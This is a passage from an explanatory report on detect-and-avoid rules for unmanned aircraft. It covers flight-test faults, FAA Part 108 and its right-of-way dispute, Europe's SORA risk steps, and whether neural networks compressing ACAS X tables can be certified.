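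The flights are more useful as a demonstration of what can go wrong between the parts of a system:

- **Airport logic.** The processor did not switch correctly to the smaller well-clear limit used near airports, because its manufacturer had not implemented the switch for that kind of transponder data. The laboratory tests had used other data sources and missed the fault.
- **Display.** DO-365C requires a text readout for traffic whose direction is unknown. The company's display had none, so the pilot repeatedly reported that the other aircraft was not shown.
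- **Radio link.** On average, 91.6% of the data packets got through, against the 98.2% that the company had calculated it needed. On one approach the link dropped out in the same places each time, for up to a few seconds, and traffic disappeared from the pilot's display. The average for the last three days, after an upgrade and on other approaches, was 98.2%.
- **Ground radar.** The radar sometimes lost aircraft well within its range, for no clear reason. It never detected the small drone, even with a reflector meant to make it look as large as a light aeroplane.

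The disappearing traffic is the kind of silent failure that the radar order rates as Major, even though no unit had to break down to cause it. Reliable Robotics suggests showing the pilot when the link is degraded. That seems a sensible minimum, because otherwise the pilot may mistake missing data for an absence of traffic.

In April 2026 Reliable Robotics announced that it had completed an FAA contract for detect-and-avoid (DAA) flights around airports, and presented the data as a way to validate the technology. Its own report describes a system that still needs considerable work. The company planned to fly a later series of cargo demonstrations under permissions it already had, testing DAA with visual observers and making the last flight with no pilot on board. Operators can thus gain experience with large unmanned aircraft before the equipment is approved, but people still do part of the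 detecting.

### The European route

In Europe, the cargo aeroplane would probably fall into EASA's certified category, in which both the aircraft and the operator need certificates. A European Technical Standard Order serves the same purpose as a TSO, and EASA and the FAA try to keep their requirements aligned.

EUROCAE's ED-271A, published in November 2024, sets out what a complete DAA system must achieve on an instrument flight in the certified category. EUROCAE says the changes from the previous version include updated alerting requirements, new performance requirements and closer agreement with ICAO's risk ratios. A separate EUROCAE document, ED-275, specifies the ACAS Xu unit, which might be used to meet the system requirements.

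Meeting ED-275 does not guarantee that a system meets ED-271A. EUROCAE published ED-275 in 2020 to work with the American DO-365B, and ED-275 states that ACAS Xu will need assessment against European DAA standards as they mature. The company would therefore have to compare ED-275 with ED-271A before offering its unit in Europe.

The United States may also approve equipment years before Europe permits it. By September 2023, airlines could use ACAS Xa to meet US rules, while European law still required TCAS II and EASA was working on a change.

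### International flights

If the cargo aeroplane flies abroad, ICAO's rules also apply. When ICAO adopted Part IV of Annex 6 in April 2024, it listed three requirements for an international flight: a licence for the remote pilot (under Annex 1), a certificate of airworthiness for the aircraft (under Annex 8) and a certificate for the operator (under Part IV). By then, ICAO had also agreed provisions on the frequencies, procedures and systems for control links.

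ICAO originally planned for Part IV to apply from 26 November 2026. The Council has probably postponed this to November 2030, so the international certificate system may not be working yet.

None of these provisions settles what DAA equipment an aircraft must carry. Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO “agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration”*, which covers an ICAO expert panel meeting that ended on 20 March 2026, lists DAA among the subjects ICAO was still finalising. The others include control-link procedures, airport operations and the interception of unmanned aircraft. The ICAO Council must adopt the DAA standards before they take effect. Until then, each country decides which DAA equipment to accept from foreign operators, and an American authorisation for the company's unit does not guarantee the aeroplane entry anywhere else.

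## What must small drones show before they fly out of sight?

Small drones mostly don't need the equipment approvals that large unmanned aircraft go through. In the United States, the operator applies to the FAA for permission to conduct a particular operation beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) and explains how the drone will avoid other aircraft. The FAA has proposed replacing most of these individual permissions with a general rule, Part 108. European operators use a risk assessment to determine how much of the surrounding traffic they must be able to detect.

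### What a waiver applicant tells the FAA

Most commercial small drones in the United States fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which requires the operator to keep the drone in sight and yield to all other aircraft. An operator who wants to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) can apply for a waiver. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 of these waivers by December 2025. FAA officials told GAO that reviewing applications takes a lot of resources because there are no current standards for the equipment these flights use, so staff have to assess each application separately.

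The FAA's form for applicants is voluntary, but it shows what the agency wants to know. The applicant gives the range at which the sensors detect another aircraft and explains how darkness, rain or trees reduce it. The applicant also describes what the remote pilot sees and hears during an alert, and whether the alert criteria differ for aircraft that don't broadcast ADS-B. Test results should include false alerts, the closest approach in each encounter and the delay in each component. Applicants need to give risk ratios only if they have calculated them, so it seems possible to get a waiver without one.

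The applicant must also work out the shortest detection distance that still leaves time to avoid a collision. In an invented example, a helicopter at 120 knots and a drone at 40 knots fly towards each other, closing at 160 knots, or 270 feet per second. If the system takes 2 seconds to raise an alert, the pilot takes 15 to respond and the drone takes 20 to get out of the way, the sensor must detect the helicopter at least 1.6 nautical miles away. If the drone manoeuvres automatically, without waiting for the pilot, about one nautical mile is enough.

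Finally, the applicant promises that the drone will yield to every crewed aircraft broadcasting ADS-B Out, and will pass over, under or ahead of it only at a "safe distance". The avoidance manoeuvre must also not create a new danger, as an immediate emergency landing might.

Applicants who want to fly small drones out of sight decide for themselves what "safe distance" means, so two operators flying over neighbouring fields could promise different distances. For large unmanned aircraft, DO-365 sets a numerical limit for remaining well clear.

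### Why most approvals rely on ADS-B

Most of the waivers use ADS-B In, whose velocity data help the operator choose a manoeuvre. The alternatives are less convenient. Wind and road noise interfere with microphones, for example, and aircraft are hard to tell from birds on camera. The FAA has also approved less common combinations, such as ADS-B with microphones or ground radar.

The applicant's promise to yield may be another reason. It covers only aircraft broadcasting ADS-B Out, which a drone can detect with a receiver alone. The form has a question about how the drone will deal with other traffic, but it contains no promise to yield to that traffic.

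The FAA asks for the receiver's sensitivity, the faintest signal it can pick up, and regards anything worse than −93 dBm as a possible sign of insufficient range. The scale is logarithmic, and in open air a receiver that needs a signal 6 decibels stronger, at −87 dBm, has half the range of one at −93 dBm.

In December 2025, officials at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid traffic. It misses aircraft that don't broadcast their position, and it depends on satellite positioning that someone can jam or fake. The FAA's waivers are hard to reconcile with this unless each approved operation takes place where such aircraft are rare or has some other protection. FAA staff can check this when they assess operations one at a time, but a general rule must itself require the protection.

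### What Part 108 would require

The FAA published its proposal for Part 108 on 7 August 2025. It sent a final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). The rule was still under review when AVweb reported on the approaching statutory deadline of 7 December 2026. The final text is not public and may differ from the proposal described here.

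Until a final rule takes effect, operators need individual approval. In 2026, for example, the FAA let the company Skyways fly a drone from Louisiana to an offshore platform under a waiver, as RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) reports.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says Part 108 would cover flights at or below 400 feet by aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds, so it would also apply to aircraft much larger than small drones. Each operator would need FAA approval for the area where it intends to fly. Every drone would have to detect and avoid cooperative aircraft automatically.

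The duty to avoid non-cooperative aircraft would apply only in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports, and in the most crowded of five categories of area, which the FAA defines by the number of people on the ground. Pilot Institute, a training company, summarises the categories below. From Category 3 upwards, each category also includes the requirements of the one before.

| Category | Where | Main requirement |
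|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than a mile from any group of 10 people | Stay 50 feet from bystanders |
| 2 | Within a mile of 10 or more people | No control links on unlicensed radio equipment |
| 3 | Within a mile of 25 or more people | Coordinate flight plans with other drone operators |
| 4 | Within half a mile of 100 or more people | Hold an operating certificate |
| 5 | Within half a mile of 2,500 or more people | Detect and avoid non-cooperative aircraft automatically |

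A drone delivering parcels in a Category 4 suburb outside Class B and C airspace could therefore rely on ADS-B and similar broadcasts. If it crossed into a Category 5 city centre, it would also need a way to detect a helicopter that was not transmitting.

The FAA chose Class B and C airspace because it believes low-flying crewed aircraft near airports are most concentrated there. AOPA (2025), the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, replies that aircraft there are also the most likely to have ADS-B Out, because the rules already require it. Crop dusters, seaplanes and ultralights mostly fly elsewhere. AOPA wants drones to be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position in all airspace.

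AOPA has the better argument on this point. For a drone that already avoids aircraft broadcasting ADS-B, the remaining risk depends on how many aircraft don't broadcast it, and a busy airport may have fewer of those than a farming district. But nobody seems to have a good count. The FAA itself asked for information on how often aircraft fly below 500 feet in controlled airspace with ADS-B Out switched off.

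### A declaration in place of a certificate

Part 108 would also change who vouches for the equipment. A large unmanned aircraft needs one FAA approval for its detect-and-avoid unit and another for the installation. A Part 108 drone would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate or the long investigation required to get one. An industry body would write a standard, and the FAA would decide whether to accept it as a means of compliance. The manufacturer would test its design and submit a declaration that the drone meets the standard. If the FAA accepted the declaration, operators could fly that model within the limits in its manual.

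According to Pilot Institute, the manufacturer would also have to inspect and test each drone it builds, open its facilities and data to the FAA, and keep flight data for at least two years. This would let the FAA look for problems once the drones are in service, when it would have much more evidence than a test programme can produce.

Unlike the approval of separate units, this arrangement makes one company responsible for the sensor, the software and the airframe together. This helps because several of the faults in Reliable Robotics' flight tests arose between parts that had worked separately. But the declaration shows only that the drone meets the standard. If the standard requires avoidance tests only against aircraft with ADS-B, a drone can comply fully and still collide with a glider that has no ADS-B.

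Under the proposal, the drones would also have to be made in the United States or in a country that has an airworthiness agreement with it covering unmanned aircraft. No such agreements exist yet, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the comments on the proposal. Manufacturers and many public safety agencies told the FAA that this requirement would exclude most of the drones now in use.

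### From remote pilot to flight coordinator

Under Part 107, a certificated remote pilot is in command of each flight. Part 108 would divide that person's responsibilities between two new positions, neither of which would require a pilot certificate.

The operations supervisor would have final authority over the safety and security of all the operator's flights, but would not normally deal with individual drones. The flight coordinator would watch the drones in flight and intervene if necessary. Pilot Institute reports that coordinators would need five hours' supervised experience on the specific model and another five every 12 months to stay current. The fact sheet lists the two positions under operators with certificates, the higher of two levels of authorisation, but Pilot Institute and NAAA, the agricultural aviators' association, understand them to apply also to operators with permits,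 the lower level. Recreational flyers would not need a supervisor.

One coordinator could oversee several drones. The manufacturer would state how many in its manual, and the FAA would evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case. A delivery company with only a permit could have up to 100 drones in its fleet.

Under the proposal, coordinators would give high-level commands, such as an instruction to land, through a simplified interface and could not steer the drone by hand. The drone would automatically avoid approaching cooperative aircraft, with the coordinator on the loop but not routinely involved.

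Many operators object to this. DLA Piper reports that commenters told the FAA the design removes human intervention as a safety backup and would ground existing operations that depend on skilled manual flying. A counter-proposal in DroneXL (2025) would keep Part 108 largely as it is but add a category for low-risk flights in which a certificated remote pilot uses an ordinary controller or a simple pre-programmed route. DroneUp, a drone company, opposes removing the remote pilot and wants coordinators to be trained like the staff who monitor air-ambulance helicopters.

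The FAA's approach is reasonable for traffic avoidance, because a person watching a fleet would often need longer than the 17 seconds that NASA's remote pilots took when each had one aircraft. At low altitude, there may not be much more time available than that.

The critics' case is stronger for the rest of the flight. In NASA's 2023 simulation, pilots most often overrode the automation because it was descending towards the ground or returning poorly to its route. A flight coordinator might notice the same mistakes but could correct them only by ending the flight. Manual control also seems worth keeping for bridge inspections, where the pilot's skill is in flying close to the structure.

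### Who gives way?

The most disputed part of the proposal would require some crewed aircraft to give way to drones. At present a small drone yields to everything. Under Part 108, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the drone would have priority unless the crewed aircraft:

- is broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device;
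- is in Class B or C airspace;
- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- is over a Category 5 area.

A crop duster working a field at 200 feet without ADS-B would usually meet none of these conditions, so its pilot would have to yield to a passing delivery drone.

The FAA received about 3,100 comments on the proposal, and more than half discussed right of way. It held two meetings with industry on 6 January 2026. Later that month, it reopened comments for 14 days, asking mainly about the alternative devices.

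Drone operators argue that crewed aircraft should broadcast their positions so that drones don't need heavier, more expensive sensors to detect them. Ambrose, in *Rulemaking Watch*, describes two trade groups' proposals. The Small UAV Coalition would let crewed aircraft below 500 feet keep their priority over drones only if they carry ADS-B Out or an equivalent. The Commercial Drone Alliance would require this equipment on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet and have drones yield to any that are broadcasting.

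The companies disagree about whether drones should also have to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Wing, which delivers parcels, opposes this requirement because it would add weight and complexity. Amazon's delivery arm says that all Part 108 drones need this ability, partly because it also helps them avoid birds and kites. DroneUp opposes giving drones priority over unequipped aircraft but supports requiring electronic equipment on all crewed aircraft.

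General aviation, which covers most private and non-airline flying, has three main objections. The first is that the aircraft that can manoeuvre more easily has traditionally given way. Many drones can stop and hover, while aeroplanes cannot and balloons can hardly steer.

Pilots also can't yield to something they haven't seen. AOPA cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The estimated chance of seeing a small drone was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for the kinds hobbyists often fly. A three-foot-wide drone seen from 1,000 feet looks about a third as wide as the full moon, and a pilot flying straight at it at 120 knots would reach it in five seconds.

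The last objection is that crewed aircraft also use low airspace. AOPA's *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule* points out that many crewed aircraft, such as helicopters working on power lines, routinely fly below 400 feet and within 50 feet of structures. AOPA says the proposal would give drones complete priority in these "shielded" areas close to structures. It wants a rule that would almost never give an unmanned aircraft priority over a crewed one.

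The collision record does little to settle the dispute, because GAO gives no flight hours to compare with the five collisions between drones and crewed aircraft and does not say whether any of the five drones were out of their operators' sight.

General aviation has the much stronger case on right of way. A rule that requires pilots to avoid a drone they cannot see may determine who is to blame after a collision, but it will prevent few collisions. The proposal also creates a problem for pilots who do have the equipment. If a helicopter's ADS-B transmitter fails without warning, the helicopter loses its priority in most low airspace without its pilot knowing. The FAA seems to have recognised this problem, since it asked in January whether alternative devices could alert users when they stop working.

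Drone operators have a better case for putting cheap transmitters on all low-flying aircraft than for being given right of way. The transmitters would help every drone with a receiver, and AOPA also supports developing them. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but decided against proposing it because of the cost.

The devices may also take time to become available. The FAA already has a standard for a simplified transmitter, the Traffic Awareness Beacon System, but GAO found that no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of development costs. The government tested portable ADS-B devices in 2024 and found that the signal weakened depending on where the device was in the cockpit, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built. These losses can compound. Some pilots also do not want to broadcast their position, for privacy reasons.

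### The European route

Under Europe's method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), the duty to detect an aircraft is the same whether or not that aircraft is transmitting. Three of SORA's ten steps deal with the risk of hitting another aircraft.

Suppose a company wants to inspect 30 kilometres of power line with a 10-kilogram drone. The drone would fly out of sight over farmland, at 330 feet (100 metres) in uncontrolled airspace. Near one end, the line passes a small airfield used by gliders.

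**Step 4 sets the initial air-risk class.** The operator follows a decision tree based on height, airspace and what is below. Uncontrolled airspace under 500 feet is ARC-b, the low class, over rural land and ARC-c over a town. The surroundings of an airfield in uncontrolled airspace are also ARC-c, so the company's route falls into two classes.

**In Step 5, the operator can lower the class** by changing where or when it flies, if it can convince the aviation authority that traffic will be lighter than assumed in the decision tree. Here the company agrees with the airfield to inspect the nearby section only on weekday mornings, when the gliding club is closed, and submits the club's flight records as evidence. If the authority accepts the evidence, the whole route becomes ARC-b.

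**Step 6 sets the required detect-and-avoid performance.** For ARC-b the level is low, with the risk ratio of 0.66 given earlier. In practice, SORA requires the company to be able to detect about half of the aircraft in the surrounding airspace and to write down when the remote pilot will act. The drone must respond to a command within 5 seconds. Descending to the height of the nearest trees or buildings, or to about 60 feet, counts as avoidance if it takes less than a minute.

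The drone has to descend 270 feet in that minute, from 330 feet to 60 feet. If the pilot needs 15 seconds to decide and the command takes the full 5 seconds, the process could take 80 seconds. A helicopter at 120 knots covers 2.7 nautical miles in that time, so the company should plan to detect the helicopter at least that far away.

An ADS-B receiver may be enough, but only if about half the local traffic transmits ADS-B. Many European gliders instead carry FLARM, a low-power collision-warning device with its own signal, so the company would probably add a FLARM receiver.

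If the authority rejects the evidence about the airfield, that section stays in ARC-c. The company would then have to detect about 90% of traffic there, which could mean adding a radar or cameras, or posting an observer. SORA also combines the air-risk class with the risk to people on the ground to set an assurance level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the company needs on matters such as maintenance and crew training. An ARC-c flight needs at least level IV, while an ARC-b flight can be as low as II. Moving the flights to weekday mornings could therefore save the company far more than the cost of a sensor.

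The main difference from Part 108 is that European operators must detect a set share of all traffic, including aircraft that don't broadcast their position. A European operator in an area full of paragliders could not meet this requirement with ADS-B alone, whereas an American operator under the proposed rule often could.

### ACAS sXu and avoiding other drones

ACAS sXu is the most developed attempt at a common detect-and-avoid system for small drones. The FAA paid MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory to develop it, using the cost-table method of the ACAS X family. RTCA published a standard for the system, DO-396, in December 2022. In its waiver form, the FAA asks applicants whether they have designed or tested their system to DO-396 or to ASTM's standard, but does not require either.

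Three years after that standard, hardly any of this was in routine use. FAA officials told GAO that adapting the ACAS family for drones flying beyond visual line of sight was still at an early stage.

One difficulty is how drones should detect each other. The FAA generally prohibits small drones from transmitting ADS-B, so a drone with only an ADS-B receiver cannot detect another drone. US drones do broadcast Remote ID, a kind of electronic number plate, but its range varies greatly. One research group told GAO that a transmitter could meet the FAA's standard and still have only a fraction of another's range.

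ACAS sXu therefore needs a direct radio link between drones to coordinate them. In 2023 the FAA asked for comments on which link to use and whether to require one. The agency has worked with industry on a candidate, "aircraft-to-everything" communication, but officials told GAO that they have no long-term plan for this link and that industry should determine what it needs.

Part 108 would rely more on planning. Before each flight, the operator would share which blocks of airspace the drone will use and when. If two delivery drones were due to cross the same street at the same moment, one operator would have to choose another route or time. Approved data companies could provide this service, or an operator could run its own. Several companies already coordinate deliveries this way around Dallas, where the FAA and NASA are collecting data on the results.

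Reserving airspace should prevent most conflicts between drones that follow their plans. It gives less protection when a drone is blown off course or swerves to avoid a helicopter, because the new path may cross airspace that another drone has reserved. Monitoring can show that the drone has left its planned path, but the other drone still needs some way to detect and avoid it.

GAO mainly criticizes the FAA for lacking a detailed plan to reach its goal of having all aircraft eventually share their positions electronically. The FAA expects the first parts of that system around 2035, according to its planning documents. Its timeline for drone detect and avoid runs to 2030 but lists no milestones after 2026. FAA officials said they had put their limited resources into Part 108 and the waivers instead. GAO recommended that the FAA set out who will do what, at what cost and by when, and the Department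 of Transportation agreed. Congress requires a broader plan for the future airspace by May 2027, which would be the natural place to decide how drones will detect each other.

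## Can a system that contains a neural network be certified?

A system probably cannot be certified yet if a neural network chooses its resolution advisories. European and American regulators are starting with less critical uses, and the first industry standard for machine learning in aircraft will not cover the software level that choosing advisories is likely to need. The published ACAS Xu standard uses a numeric table. Its only connection to neural networks is research on using them to make that table smaller.

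### Why anyone would want one

Neural networks are attractive because they need less memory than the tables used by ACAS X. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) put the raw output of the ACAS X computation at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned the horizontal ACAS Xu table by a factor of about 180, it took more than 2 gigabytes, and an aircraft would need at least 4 gigabytes to hold the system. The flight management computer they use for comparison has 512 megabytes.

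A manufacturer designing a new unit could fit more memory, and Katz and colleagues note that standard compression also works on the table. The case for a network is therefore strongest where the software has to run on a computer the aircraft already carries.

A network for this job is a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in the state of the encounter and scores each advisory, and the equipment picks the one with the highest score. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the network's advisories match the table's as closely as possible. One of DLR's horizontal networks has about 21,000 weights, which fit in less than 100 kilobytes, and replaces a table covering 53,792 states. But the match is approximate, and an error could turn the aircraft towards the traffic.

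### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

Under DO-178C, a developer traces each requirement to the code that implements it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this doesn't work for a trained network. Suppose a requirement forbids turning left towards an aircraft close by on the left. In a rule-based system like TCAS II, an engineer can point to the rules that implement it. In a network, the behaviour comes from all the weights together, and a reader can't interpret any single weight on its own.

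The usual tests also provide little assurance for a neural network. Its program repeats the same few arithmetic operations many times, so a single test can execute every statement, as Level C requires, while leaving almost every possible encounter untested.

Another difficulty is that developers train the network on powerful computers and then move it to a much smaller computer on the aircraft, where slight differences in arithmetic could change the network's output.

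In one respect, though, collision avoidance is an unusually easy case, because engineers can check the network against the table, which gives a reference answer for every state it contains. For a network that processes camera images of a runway, nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image.

### EASA's levels and learning assurance

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how much they leave to a person. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

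| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting recorded encounters after a flight |
| 1 | Assists a person | An advisory that the remote pilot flies |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | An automatic response that the pilot can override |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention at the time | An automatic response after a lost link |

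The same aircraft could move from Level 2 to Level 3 mid-flight if its control link failed. A manufacturer that wants automatic avoidance to continue after the link is lost would presumably have to plan for Level 3 from the start.

For the network itself, EASA asks for "learning assurance": evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on inputs it has not met before. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, running down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. The main steps are:

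1. Define what the network must do and the conditions in which it will operate, known as its operational design domain.
2. Collect data and check that they cover those conditions in the right proportions.
3. Train the network and verify it.
4. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
5. Verify the converted network against the original requirements.

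In the third step, the applicant must quantify how much worse the network could perform on new inputs than on those used to develop it, which is one of the hardest demands. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA accepts in its guidance that the theoretical limits on this difference are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only networks trained before installation on examples with known answers, and none in software at Level A or B, the two most demanding levels. ACAS Xu may need Level B. If it does, EASA will not accept a network that chooses its resolution advisories for now.

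A network that only detects traffic has a better chance of certification, because a camera system might well need only Level C, like most of the radar's software. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway-overrun alerts, followed by traffic detection, as the likely first applications.

### Rules and standards in December 2026

Most of the relevant documents are still drafts.

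| Document | What it covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3 and further AI techniques | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for trustworthy AI | Published 10 November 2025; responses to comments pending in September 2026 |
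| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Industry standard for machine learning, up to Level C | Draft; publication due 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Principles for approving AI | Published 2024 |
| EU AI Act | General AI law, applied to aviation through EASA's rules | In force since 1 August 2024; duties phased in |

NPA 2025-07 would turn the guidance in the concept papers into regulatory requirements. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that a second proposal will adapt these requirements to individual parts of aviation. Until both proposals are final, EASA can approve a system only under conditions written for that project.

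The AI Act applies to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA wrote the 2025 proposal in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A manufacturer can therefore expect to meet those requirements mainly through aviation certification, rather than through a separate process for AI products in general.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up the committee for the joint standard in 2019. SAE calls the document ARP6983 (AS6983 in earlier papers), and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. The committee was then aiming for June 2026, but the target has since moved to the end of December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page.

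The draft has almost the same limits as EASA's policy. It covers only networks that stop learning before installation, and a manufacturer cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for anything above Level C. A later edition should add reinforcement learning. There is no agreement yet on Levels A and B.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a different objection to the draft, which is that it should focus more on the finished network and less on the process that produced it. The FAA expects applicants to measure, for example, how far the output is from the correct answer and how much it changes when the input changes slightly. This emphasis seems more useful for collision avoidance, because an engineer can check the finished network against the table regardless of how the network was trained.

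The FAA's roadmap relies on existing rules wherever they work and deals with new problems project by project. In one early project, Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally demanding calculation of the best cruising altitude with a compact neural network, and the FAA and the company agreed in an issue paper on what evidence would be enough. The network's purpose was much the same as in ACAS Xu, but it is at Level D and only makes suggestions, so a poor one might waste fuel, whereas a wrong resolution advisory from ACAS Xu could cause a collision.

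### What researchers have proved about ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first tool built to produce formal proofs about deep networks. Its developers tried it on early ACAS Xu networks.

Each node in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. If an engineer knew which nodes were passing on zero, the network would reduce to linear equations. But DLR's horizontal networks have 300 such nodes, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, too many to check one by one.

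Reluplex searches for an input that would break a stated property without trying every combination of node states. It leaves most nodes undecided and splits the problem into cases only where it has to. Any such input it finds gives the engineers an example of the fault, and ruling out every possibility proves that the property holds.

Christensen and colleagues write that researchers used it to prove ten properties of the early networks. A typical property might be that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Each proof covers every input in a chosen region, but only for the property the researchers specified.

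The method's computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Later tools save time by calculating an outer boundary around all the outputs that a region could produce. If everything inside the boundary is safe, so is the network in that region. If anything inside it is unsafe, the network may be unsafe or the boundary may be too wide. A 2023 comparison of several tools on collision-avoidance networks found none that could both settle every question and handle large problems.

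Proving a property of a single advisory also establishes little about a whole encounter, in which the system issues a series of advisories and the aircraft respond. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer proved some avoidance properties for complete encounters, using simplified open-source systems called HCAS (for turns) and VCAS (for climbs and descents). None of these proofs showed that a network agreed with its entire table.

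### The safety net

A safety net accepts that the network will make mistakes and stores a correction for each one. The name has nothing to do with the layers of protection in air traffic. Christensen and colleagues built theirs for HCAS and VCAS, and reported the results in August 2026. The design works as follows:

1. Train the network to reproduce the table's preferred advisory in every state on the table's grid.
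2. Run the trained network on every one of those states and compare its answer with the table's.
3. Wherever they differ, store the state and the table's answer in a separate list.
4. In flight, round the current state to the nearest grid point and look for it in the list. If it is there, use the stored answer. Otherwise, use the network's.

Suppose the table gives "strong left" for a particular state and the network gives "weak left". That state goes into the list, and the combined system outputs "strong left". Even with a poor network, the combined system would match the table at every grid point, although it would need a very long list.

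The team split each system into many small networks and tried three types of node, several sizes and two training targets. Networks trained to reproduce only the best advisory made far fewer errors than those trained to reproduce the score of every advisory. Large networks did no better than medium ones.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers, nodes in each | 3, with 100 | 5, with 100 |
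| Grid states, all networks | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A mebibyte (MiB) is slightly more than a megabyte. The horizontal system is about 860 times smaller than the full ACAS X table, which takes up 4 gibibytes, and the vertical system is about 18 times smaller. Both produce a result in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a desktop computer, while in ACAS X a result is required only once a second.

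An earlier safety net, which Damour and colleagues published in 2021, divided the space into boxes instead of points. If a verification tool could not prove that the network's answers were consistent with the table throughout a box, the box went into the list. This method also covers the states between grid points. But the team applied it to only one time to closest approach and one pair of speeds, and that alone took 304,000 boxes.

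### Does it really save memory?

The size comparison is misleading, because 4 GiB is the size of the full ACAS X table, and the safety nets reproduce much smaller tables. A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the preferred advisory for every state on the same grids, stored at one byte each. That list takes about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is smaller than the safety net in both cases.

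Christensen and colleagues point out that their corrections are stored inefficiently, and estimate that a tighter format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB. The plain list for VCAS can also shrink, to about 17 MiB, because there are only nine possible advisories and each can be stored in half a byte.

A network might still be worthwhile on the full-size problem, where the tables are far larger, but this depends on how often it disagrees with the table. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full ACAS Xu grid would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. If the real system also used 40 networks and they agreed with the table as often as in HCAS, there would be about 170 million corrections. At the 13 bytes per correction proposed for HCAS, these would take more than 2 gigabytes, several times the flight computer's memory. Christensen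 and colleagues warn that the sizes they report do not predict those of a certified system.

### What agreement with the table leaves open

The guarantee applies only at grid points, and real aircraft are almost always between them. In HCAS the bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 15,000 feet, that is a position error of almost 1,200 feet, more than twice the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision.

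ACAS X deals with this by interpolating between the scores at neighbouring points. Rounding can give a different answer. Take two neighbouring points with these invented scores, where higher is better:

| | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Point A | 10 | 8 |
| Point B | 2 | 9 |
| 40% of the way from A to B, interpolated | 6.8 | 8.4 |

The aircraft is closer to point A, so the safety net advises a left turn. Interpolating between the two points gives a right turn, because a left turn is a much worse choice at point B. The safety net matches the table exactly at both points, but between them its advisory is the opposite of the interpolated one.

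It can't interpolate because its networks learned only which advisory is best, not the scores. ACAS X also uses those scores to allow for sensor errors, follow coordination messages and deal with several aircraft at once. A safety net for a real system would have to keep the scores or do all this another way. Judging by DLR's comparison of training targets, keeping the scores would probably mean more errors and a longer list.

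The simplified systems also leave out much of the problem. In HCAS, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second (118 knots), while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. DLR's concept assumes that every aircraft broadcasts ADS-B and that no two systems coordinate.

Exact agreement between the network and the table would be a reason to apply the table's test results to the network, but only if the two also agree between grid points. It would not show that the table is right. If the model behind the table underestimates how sharply other aircraft turn, the network will reproduce that mistake. The table still needs the simulations and flight tests that any collision-avoidance logic needs.

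Christensen and colleagues argue that their exhaustive check automatically satisfies several of EASA's objectives, including the one on performance with new inputs. Their argument is convincing if the grid counts as the whole operating domain, but the aircraft operates in the continuous space around it. Proposed Issue 03 would also split the objective on new inputs in two, requiring one estimate before testing and another after. They say the safety net satisfies only the second.

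A practical advantage of the exhaustive check is that a manufacturer could repeat it on the aircraft's own computer, which would catch any differences in arithmetic. Checking all 36.5 million VCAS states would take about half an hour at the speed of DLR's desktop machine. A computer a hundred times slower would take two days, which is still manageable. The manufacturer could then argue that the network is just a form of data compression and ask for approval under ordinary software rules. That argument seems reasonable for a system that works only at grid points, but the regulator would have to accept it case by case.

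### Checking the test data

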